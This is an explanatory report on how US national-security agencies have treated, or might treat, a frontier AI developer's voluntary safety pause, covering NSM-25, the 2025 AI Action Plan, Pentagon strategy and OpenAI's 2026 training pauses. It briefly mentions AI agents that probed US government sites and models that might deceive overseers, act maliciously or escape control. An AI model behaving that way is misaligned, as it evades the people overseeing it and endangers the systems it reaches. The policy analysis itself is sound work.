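# US national-security policy on slowing frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

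## What a safety pause is and which agencies would respond to one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In the United States, private companies do that work, and the federal government now regards it as a national-security matter. A voluntary safety pause is a developer's own decision to stop or delay training, testing or research because it doubts that the work is safe. US policy on such pauses is unsettled, and much of the evidence about it dates from 2026.

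The government faces a problem when a company finds signs that its newest model is unsafe and stops training, because the armed forces and the intelligence agencies already use the company's older models and its Chinese competitors are still training theirs. Officials in Washington must decide whether to help the company, leave it alone or try to make it start again. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training twice within three months in 2026, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

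### Four kinds of slowing down

People who talk about slowing AI may mean stopping a training run, limiting a release, halting one line of research, or refusing a military use. A government can support one of these and oppose another.

Stopping a training run delays the next model but does not affect anything customers already use. Real pauses also tend to be partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. An agency's tolerance of a two-week partial pause does not show that it would accept a complete stop lasting six months.

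A release limit restricts who may use a finished model, but the developer can go on training the next one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, only about 20 companies got it at first, each with the government's approval, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Security agencies have an obvious reason to like release limits, which can leave them with a capability that almost nobody else has. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), developers can volunteer their strongest models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A training pause gives the agencies no new capability, so their support for release limits is weak evidence that they would support a pause.

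A still narrower pause halts one line of research. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results. The government made that request because of its own concerns. A company that pauses because it doubts its own model is asking officials to accept its judgement, possibly when they want faster progress, and they may not do so as readily as they act on their own concerns.

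A developer can refuse military uses of its models without slowing its work on new ones. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its own limits. In February 2026, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from defence work on security grounds. The designation shows that officials were willing to use a severe tool against a leading American developer, but the dispute was over uses of an existing model, not a pause in training a new one.

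Contracts could shrink that difference. If a developer has promised the Pentagon its newest models as they appear, a long pause would break that commitment. An agency with several suppliers would probably find a pause by one developer much easier to accept than a joint pause, because it could use a rival's models in the meantime. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the security agencies to bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors".

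### Six possible responses

The government could respond to a pause in six ways, from the friendliest to the most hostile. The example is invented where no real event illustrates a response.

- Request it: officials ask developers to stop, as the administration did over encryption research in 2026.
- Permit it: a company tells the government that it has stopped training, and no agency acts.
- Refuse to help with it: a company asks for rules that would slow its rivals too, and the president turns it down.
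- Press against it: a senior official telephones the chief executive to say that the pause helps China and that the next contract is in doubt.
- Punish it: the Pentagon cancels the company's contracts or designates it a supply-chain risk because it paused.
- Override it: the government orders the company to restart the training run, or takes over the model and the computers and continues the work itself.

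A refusal to help may determine whether a pause lasts, because a company that stops alone falls behind every rival that continues. For this reason, OpenAI has promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

Different officials can also be at different steps at the same time. Condon recorded that Trump told reporters in late September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to VandeHei, members of the same administration had been talking privately with the laboratories about the encryption problem since the summer. Neither Trump's statement nor those talks should be taken as the view of the whole government.

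### Who would decide

Neither of the two directives Trump signed in June 2026 names an official to handle a company's pause. Several bodies could claim responsibility for it.

The president is at the top, and the president's senior advisers settle security policy in the National Security Council. The White House also includes the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends government networks, belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence heads. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models.

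| Body | Test models? | Buy them? | Punish a supplier? | Issue orders to a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | Through agencies | Through agencies | Through agencies | Yes, where a statute allows |
| National Security Council | No | No | No | No; it coordinates |
| Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with powers from statute or the president |
| NSA | Yes, including classified tests | Yes, for its own work | By ending its own contracts | No general power |
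| Director of National Intelligence | Through intelligence agencies | Through intelligence agencies | By ending intelligence contracts | No general power |
| National Cyber Director; Science and Technology Policy | No | No | No | No; they make requests |
| CAISI | Yes, with the developer's consent | No | No | No, though the Commerce Department can |

Testing matters to a pause because someone in government has to judge whether the company's alarm is justified. The National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, made the AI Safety Institute the "primary point of contact" for developers on testing, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The institute was to work with the NSA's AI Security Center on classified tests of cyber capabilities. Trump's order of 2 June shifted responsibility towards the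 NSA. The NSA's director now decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

CAISI still tests models. It ran the additional tests on GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). VandeHei, a journalist, nevertheless calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the top models, though the GPT-5.6 tests cast a little doubt on his judgement. Both agencies' published testing work centres on security threats such as hacking, so a developer worried that its model had begun to deceive its overseers might find fewer officials equipped to confirm it.

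The agencies that buy AI have most of the power to punish developers. The White House memorandum directs the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. One policy is that no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which US forces depend. On a plain reading, a developer could stop training a new model without violating this policy if it kept its old ones running, but it would face a much greater risk of penalty if it switched off a deployed model it had concluded was dangerous.

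The Commerce Department has the power that officials have most visibly used to give a developer an order. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the Fable and Mythos models. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it switched off both models for all customers to comply. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Such an order can take a product off the market, and perhaps slow research by locking out foreign staff, but it cannot make anyone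 train a model. To override a pause, the government would need a different power, most likely the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence.

The White House offices have influence but little formal authority. The National Cyber Director's office and the science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and OpenAI agreed although it disliked the arrangement.

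In October 2026, Trump created another centre of power by putting Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The appointment gives an intelligence chief charge of broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions, as DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Clayton is also the president's principal adviser on intelligence, according to ODNI. If a developer stopped training, Clayton would probably be among the first officials it had to convince.

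### How far to trust the evidence

Policy documents are good evidence of what a president wants agencies to pursue, but they are poor guides to cases their drafters did not have in mind. A successor can also discard them. Trump's memorandum replaced NSM-25 after less than two years. Readers also disagree about how to interpret them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, takes the two June directives as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". That fits the new testing arrangements, but the memorandum's stated policy is to accelerate the development and use of AI for national security. The caution concerns who gets hold of powerful models and what they do with them, not the pace of training.

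The June order shows that policy documents alone are an unreliable guide to what the government will do. In it, Trump declared that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing for the release of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models. This did not legally contradict the order, which left agencies' existing statutory powers intact. According to Just Security, the department most likely acted under a 2018 export-control law.

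Statements commit officials to even less. In July an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6 widely. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases. That may be legally correct, but it is hard to believe as a description of the preceding two weeks, because OpenAI had been holding the model back at the government's request and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted assurance that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Trump called a voluntary safety accord with AI companies "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), which likewise expresses an attitude but creates no legal obligation.

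Contracts are binding, so a clause about delivering new models would matter more than a speech about winning a race. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). But what a supplier owes when it has no new model to supply depends on the text of its contract, not on the announcement.

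What the government has done deserves the most weight as evidence, because its actions have real consequences. The order against Anthropic interrupted a product that the company said hundreds of millions of people used. But there are few such cases, and each is unusual in some way. Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. If so, the order is weak evidence of how officials would treat a developer they liked.

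Much of the record is also secret. Part of NSM-25 was classified, its replacement calls for a classified annex, and the Commerce Department does not publish its is-informed letters. VandeHei writes that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name the models or give reasons. If so, officials slow AI down more often than the public record shows. The secrecy could equally hide private pressure on a company to keep going, and it is probably greatest around the NSA, one of the agencies whose attitude matters most.

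### Timeline

- 24 October 2024: President Biden signs NSM-25.
- July 2025: the Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, a strategy that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises as a call to remove onerous regulations.
- February 2026: the Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- May 2026: the Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks.
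- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary testing of frontier models; a memorandum replacing NSM-25 follows within days.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models, until 30 June.
- 25 June 2026: Axios reports that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training; it halts training again in late September.
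- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 6 December 2026: Axios reports that the NSA has been reviewing, and sometimes slowing, unreleased models.

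## What the 2024 National Security Memorandum says about pace and safety

In NSM-25, President Biden told agencies to help American AI companies stay ahead and to adopt their models faster. He also told them to test new models for dangers, but he gave no official the power to stop, delay or restart a company's work. President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, before OpenAI's two training pauses that year. The memorandum is therefore evidence of how the Biden administration thought about pace and safety, but not of how officials behaved when a developer paused training.

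Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, required the memorandum, known as NSM-25. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the memorandum was meant to guide the adoption of AI for national security and to address adversaries' possible uses of it. Neither task concerned how fast companies should train models. In the order, Biden also used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but the public text of NSM-25 does not mention that law.

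### Orders to build and adopt faster

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden warned that the country risks "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government does not use AI with "responsible speed" or if American AI is not safe and trustworthy. He added that giving up the technological lead would erode safety and human rights around the world. On that view, a developer could not defend a long pause by citing safety alone, because officials could reply that falling behind was dangerous too. A separate White House statement on the memorandum's economic side more bluntly called leadership in the most advanced models "vital for our national security".

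Most of the memorandum's orders on pace dealt with things AI companies lacked. Biden made it a national-security priority to bring foreign AI experts into the country, and gave his national security adviser 90 days to convene agencies to discuss faster visas. He wrote that keeping the US lead depended on building the most sophisticated chips and computing facilities. He told the White House chief of staff to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines.

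Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum with a speech warning that the country could fall behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The think tank CSIS compared his figure with total US generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. It also pointed out that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and permits, so the White House could do little more than coordinate.

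The memorandum set separate deadlines for protecting AI from espionage. National Security Council and intelligence staff had 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities covered threats to the AI industry, and the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the most vulnerable points in the supply chain. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet, describes foreign operations against American AI companies as a top-tier target for intelligence collection. Although nobody at the launch made this argument, good security would probably make a pause easier for officials to accept, since a rival that cannot steal the unfinished model has to catch up on its own.

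Biden also wanted agencies to buy and use AI sooner. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days from the memorandum's date to set up a working group on procurement, and the group had 210 days from that date to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules. Sullivan wanted agencies to put the most advanced systems to use "just after they're developed".

Paul Scharre explained the urgency in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors, he wrote, and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the American lead did not amount to much. By those figures, a training pause of a few months would have harmed the armed forces little, because they had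 not yet adopted models already on sale. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has agreements to put leading companies' systems on its classified networks.

None of these orders set a pace for developers. Biden came closest when he told several agencies to use their existing powers to invest in AI and encourage private investment, and to assess whether they needed new powers to do so. A government can speed up an industry with money and permits, but neither would oblige a company to resume a training run.

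### Voluntary tests and what followed a bad result

The memorandum's safety orders centred on the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI. The memorandum gave it 180 days to seek, "subject to private sector cooperation", voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests would measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the building of other models with these abilities.

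The institute's remit extended beyond hacking because Biden's definition of AI safety also covered harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models". A developer's fear of losing control of its own system would therefore have fallen within that remit. The voluntary framework that Trump created on 2 June 2026 is for assessing cyber capabilities, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

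Some tests needed secret information. The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified testing of models' usefulness in cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same time to seek similar testing for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to finish a first evaluation of one frontier model within 180 days of the memorandum and no more than 30 days after receiving the model. It had to test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out more dangerous abilities. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days.

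| Order in NSM-25 | Who had to act | Days allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group on buying AI | Pentagon, Director of National Intelligence | 30 | 23 November 2024 |
| Convene agencies on faster visas | National security adviser | 90 | 22 January 2025 |
| Develop classified cyber testing | NSA | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
| Seek to develop nuclear and radiological testing | Energy Department | 120 | 21 February 2025 |
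| Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models | AI Safety Institute | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | Energy Department | 180 | 22 April 2025 |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security, AI Safety Institute | 210 | 22 May 2025 |
| Report to the president on test findings | AI Safety Institute | 270 | 21 July 2025 |

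Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, so the Trump administration inherited every deadline in the table except the first. Vivek Chilukuri noted in CNAS' comments at the time that any deadline after 20 January 2025 depended on the next administration choosing to meet it.

The memorandum has only a short passage on what happens when a test goes badly. If the institute or another agency found that people could use a model to harm public safety significantly, the institute would pass the finding to the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. The memorandum did not require the developer to reply or fix the problem, and it gave no official the power to hold back the release.

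The Energy Department had a slightly stronger basis for acting. In its yearly assessment for the president, it had to advise whether any "corrective action" was necessary, including action to protect nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. If a model revealed weapons secrets, the government might therefore have had a law to enforce. But that power would have come from the 1954 act rather than the memorandum, and it would not have covered models that were dangerous in other ways.

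### No power to stop, delay or restart development

The public text of NSM-25 gives binding instructions only to government agencies. It describes companies as voluntary participants, suppliers and possible victims of theft. Officials could not use the memorandum to halt a training run, postpone a release or make a company resume work it had stopped.

The final section preserves the powers agencies already had under other laws. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that paused could not have relied on the memorandum's safety language for legal protection.

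The memorandum's classified annex is unlikely to contain a secret power over American developers, since an official said on the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". On the same call, a journalist asked whether the administration wanted to turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into firm requirements. An official replied that work with Congress was continuing, but that the memorandum was mainly about the commitments the government could make for its own use of AI.

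### Limits on the government's own use

Those commitments are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibits nine kinds of AI use, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights and removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It allows agencies to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and under trained supervision. For autonomous weapons, the framework defers to a separate Pentagon directive.

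For "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had 180 days to begin following minimum safeguards. They had to weigh benefits against risks and test the system in realistic conditions. An agency could not use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, or if testing did not show that it worked and that the risks were under control. This is the clearest stopping rule in either document, and it applies only to the government's own use of AI. If a developer had announced that a model already in service was unsafe, an agency following the framework would have had good reason to reconsider using it, but no authority over the developer.

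Agencies could waive even this rule when military need conflicted with caution, but they had to record the decision. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, if following the safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to tell agency leaders at once and the national security adviser within three days.

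### Whether safety was a way of moving faster

Sullivan argued that work on safety would help agencies "move faster, not slow us down", because officials who lack confidence in a system are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. He cited the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. An official on the press call made a similar argument for the list of prohibited uses, saying that agencies experiment less when nobody has told them what is allowed. CSIS added that civil servants fear breaking rules they don't know about, and that clear procedures would ease that fear.

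This argument is a convincing account of why the administration wrote the safety provisions. It closely fits the framework and the analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Igor Mikolic-Torreira listed faster development of cutting-edge AI among the memorandum's purposes. It is less certain that the argument is true, because Sullivan offered an analogy and no evidence from AI, and both he and the official on the call were promoting their own policy.

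The argument also holds only if the model passes its tests. A standard can speed up the adoption of a system that meets it, but it provides no guidance on what to do with one that fails. A safety pause begins with such a failure, or the fear of one, and Sullivan did not discuss that case in his prepared remarks. Scharre thought it significant that Biden acknowledged the possibility of accidental harm at all, because so much of the memorandum concerned the danger of falling behind.

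### Whether officials would have accepted a delay

The testing provisions suggest that officials expected some releases to slip and would have tolerated the delay. Testing a model before release has little purpose if the result can never affect the release date. The AI Safety Institute was to give developers feedback on "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment", and mitigations take time to implement. It also had to tell the president each year whether it had judged such mitigations necessary and whether they had worked.

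But this shows a willingness to accept a release limit that the developer had chosen, and is much weaker evidence of a willingness to accept a training pause. The institute was to test models before "public deployment or release", by which point most of the training is over. Biden also ordered the institute to advise developers on managing risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and the NSA and other agencies to publish advice on dealing with cybersecurity weaknesses during training. Such guidance might have encouraged a cautious company to stop a training run, and the company could have cited it in its defence, but the memorandum contains no request to stop.

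The institute might also have struggled to assess a developer's warning quickly. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the following year for which the institute was fully or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. He also found the division of labour between the institute and expert agencies such as the NSA unclear. With little independent confirmation, officials would have had to rely heavily on the company's word.

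In late 2024, the administration would very probably have let a company hold back a finished model after a bad test. The memorandum does not make clear how officials would have responded if a leading laboratory had stopped training for six months. It contains no penalty for doing so, and sympathetic officials could have cited its concern with accidents. Others could have cited its premise that losing the lead endangers the country, and might have pressed the company to resume.

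### What survived the change of administration

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). His letter to the Speaker of the House that March, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms the revocation. The 2023 order had required NSM-25, but the memorandum was a separate directive, so the revocation did not rescind it. Trump told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend rescissions within 45 days, according to a summary of Executive Order 14148 by LegisTrack, a legislation-tracking site.

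The memorandum then stayed formally in force for more than a year, including when the administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trump ended it on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". In 2024 CSIS had thought that a second Trump administration might cancel only particular provisions, but he replaced the whole document. Agencies may not have carried out the memorandum's orders while it was in force, since a president can neglect a predecessor's memorandum without rescinding it.

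NSPM-11 almost certainly ended the companion framework too. It does not name the framework, but Biden's officials wrote it to carry out a section of NSM-25, so it falls under "associated guidance". Trump ordered a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The public text of NSPM-11 does not repeat the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions. The practice may not have changed, because other rules may require human involvement and the new memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

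The White House said it replaced NSM-25 because the memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about suppliers fits the text poorly, since NSM-25 told agencies to promote competition and make it easier for inexperienced contractors to bid. Although neither reason was an objection to testing models before release, Trump dropped the testing orders. NSPM-11 gives the Commerce Department no role and orders no tests of commercial models before their public release, a subject he had addressed in his order three days earlier.

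Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That exaggerates the contrast, because Biden also ordered faster adoption and Sullivan told his military audience to "do it fast". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is more accurate, if the guardrails are the framework's detailed limits on use. Trump kept the idea that agencies need AI they can trust. He ordered them to prioritise research on making systems reliable and controllable, and to write standard testing methods for national security use.

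The more important change for a developer considering a pause concerns models already in use. NSM-25 has no equivalent of Trump's policy against suppliers disabling AI systems that US forces depend on, so before June 2026 a supplier that withdrew a dangerous model might have breached its contract but would not have violated a presidential policy.

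## What the 2025 AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy say

The Trump administration set out its own approach in two documents while NSM-25 was still formally in force. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race between countries. In a strategy memorandum of January 2026, the defence secretary told the armed forces to start using new models within weeks of their release. Neither document covers what officials should do if an American company stops training its next model.

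### A race with no finish line

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI, Trump signed a short replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write a plan for doing so. It uses the word "safe" only in citing the title of Biden's order.

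Trump also told the advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. On a plain reading, the review covered NSM-25, which Biden's order had required, yet the memorandum remained in place for another 16 months. Perhaps the reviewers did not consider it much of an obstacle, or nobody had dealt with it yet.

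The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in 2025, signed by the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser Marco Rubio. They wrote that the United States must win the AI race as it had won the space race, and that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

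By that measure, the spread of American AI matters as much as the power of the best model. The advisers thought the main bottleneck was slow adoption by large organisations, not necessarily a shortage of models. If they were right, one laboratory's pause of a few months would do little harm to the goal they cared about most. But they also wrote that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and a long pause by the leading developer could put that at risk. The plan has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which in popular memory ended the space race, so it never describes a lead large enough for a company to slow down.

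Most of the obstacles that the 2025 AI Action Plan sought to remove were created by government, and the plan did not describe developers as too cautious. It proposed repealing federal rules that hinder AI, directing AI funding away from states with burdensome regulations, and reopening Federal Trade Commission cases that burdened AI companies. It quoted Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" the technology.

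The plan says the decision whether to release a model openly, for anyone to download and modify, is "fundamentally up to the developer". That sentence concerns how to publish a finished model and implies little about a training run, so it would offer little support to a company defending a pause.

### Research, testing and accidents

The 2025 AI Action Plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, on interpretability (why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make it fail). It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

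A developer that paused because it did not understand its own model could point out that the White House had described the same problem in the AI Action Plan. The plan, however, calls for research because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, and argues that breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes security work. CSET's summary, *Trump's Plan for AI*, gives the same motive. This reasoning resembles Sullivan's argument that safety work speeds up adoption, but it offers no guidance for the period before a breakthrough.

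The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This was partly because dangers found in American models would preview what foreign adversaries would soon have. The plan did not recommend what to do if an evaluation found such a danger. NSM-25 had at least required agencies to share such findings with the developer, along with any advice on reducing the risk.

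The plan's list of risks is also narrower than that of NSM-25, which had called for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own. The plan mentions "malicious behavior" by an AI system only in connection with adversaries' models, which CAISI was to check for backdoors (hidden ways in). The plan introduces its list with "such as", so CAISI could still have tested American models for deception or escape, but nobody had instructed it to do so.

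The AI Action Plan's passage on AI incidents also covers only systems already in use, such as those at a hospital or power company. It calls for the government to prepare for AI failures so that they do little damage to critical services and infrastructure. It proposes changing the federal playbooks for cyber incidents so that security officers would consult their agency's chief AI officer and CAISI. It also suggests equipping response teams with "fly-away kits". The plan does not assign anyone to help a laboratory that loses confidence in an unreleased model.

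The 2025 AI Action Plan recommends compulsory safety rules for buying synthetic DNA, but nothing comparable for frontier AI developers. To stop people from making dangerous pathogens, it would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

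### Computing power in a national emergency

The 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to "codify priority access to computing resources" in a national emergency, so that it can make full use of AI during a major conflict. This recommendation bears on whether the government could take over work that a company had stopped.

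This is much weaker than a power to override a pause. The Pentagon would get access to computers only in an emergency, and only through agreements that companies had signed. To continue somebody else's training run, it would also need the unfinished model, the training software and data, and people who knew how to use them, and the advisers did not suggest taking any of those.

Even so, a developer that rents its computers might have no say in such an agreement, because the cloud provider would sign it. If the developer paused during a war, the Pentagon could claim the idle machines, which might make the pause harder to end. The same clause could also slow AI development, since military jobs would displace commercial training runs.

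The 2025 AI Action Plan mentions the Defense Production Act once, as one of several sources of money for manufacturing technologies such as drones and robots. It does not propose using the act to direct AI developers. Trump's later memorandum, NSPM-11, gives officials 90 days to write a roadmap for the security agencies' access to computing, including new high-security facilities. These facilities would make the agencies less dependent on cloud companies in a crisis, but the agencies would still need a developer's models to run there.

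### The Pentagon's preference for speed

The Department of War (2026) published its strategy as a six-page memorandum from Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January. He told them to build an "AI-first" fighting force and launched seven "pace-setting projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies would look for new ways of fighting with AI. Another, GenAI.mil, would give leading American models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff. Each project had to produce a first demonstration within six months. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact.

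In the memorandum's best-known sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research, the term means making sure that systems pursue the objectives people intended, and the think tank CNAS (2026) read it that way. That meaning is more likely in a document about AI models, though he could conceivably have meant poor coordination, because elsewhere in the memorandum he used "align" only for policies that agree with one another.

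On that reading, Hegseth was willing to let the armed forces use models that might not behave exactly as intended. His next sentence ordered officials to measure "deployment velocity", so he was writing about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI. He did not ask companies to train models they distrusted, and he offered no estimate of either risk. Even so, an official who agreed with him would probably be hard to persuade that a developer should pause because of doubts about alignment.

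A later strategy for using AI on warships and with Marine Corps units repeats this trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. CNAS called the urgency of Hegseth's strategy appropriate, but argued that alignment would only become more important.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". A supplier's ability to support that pace would be a "primary procurement criterion".

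The 30 days begin when a company releases a model to the public, so if a developer paused training and released nothing, neither it nor the Pentagon would miss the deadline. The developer could still lose its place at the Pentagon, even if no official decided to punish it. Hegseth wanted future funding to depend mainly on how much staff used each AI system and how much it helped their missions, and a company with an ageing model would probably do worse on both measures than a rival with a new one.

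To meet such deadlines, Hegseth told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He listed testing and certification among the areas where they should remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Biden's framework, which included testing rules for high-impact systems, was still formally in force, but Hegseth did not mention it. He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days.

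### What Congress asked for

Three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum, Congress had given the Pentagon more cautious instructions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the armed forces. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) records. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff were to lead it.

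The committee covers AI more advanced than any that exists, including artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that match people across most intellectual work. It must forecast how frontier models will develop and write a policy for adopting them and limiting their risks. It must also propose safeguards to maintain "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and assess how well people could overrule an AI system. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

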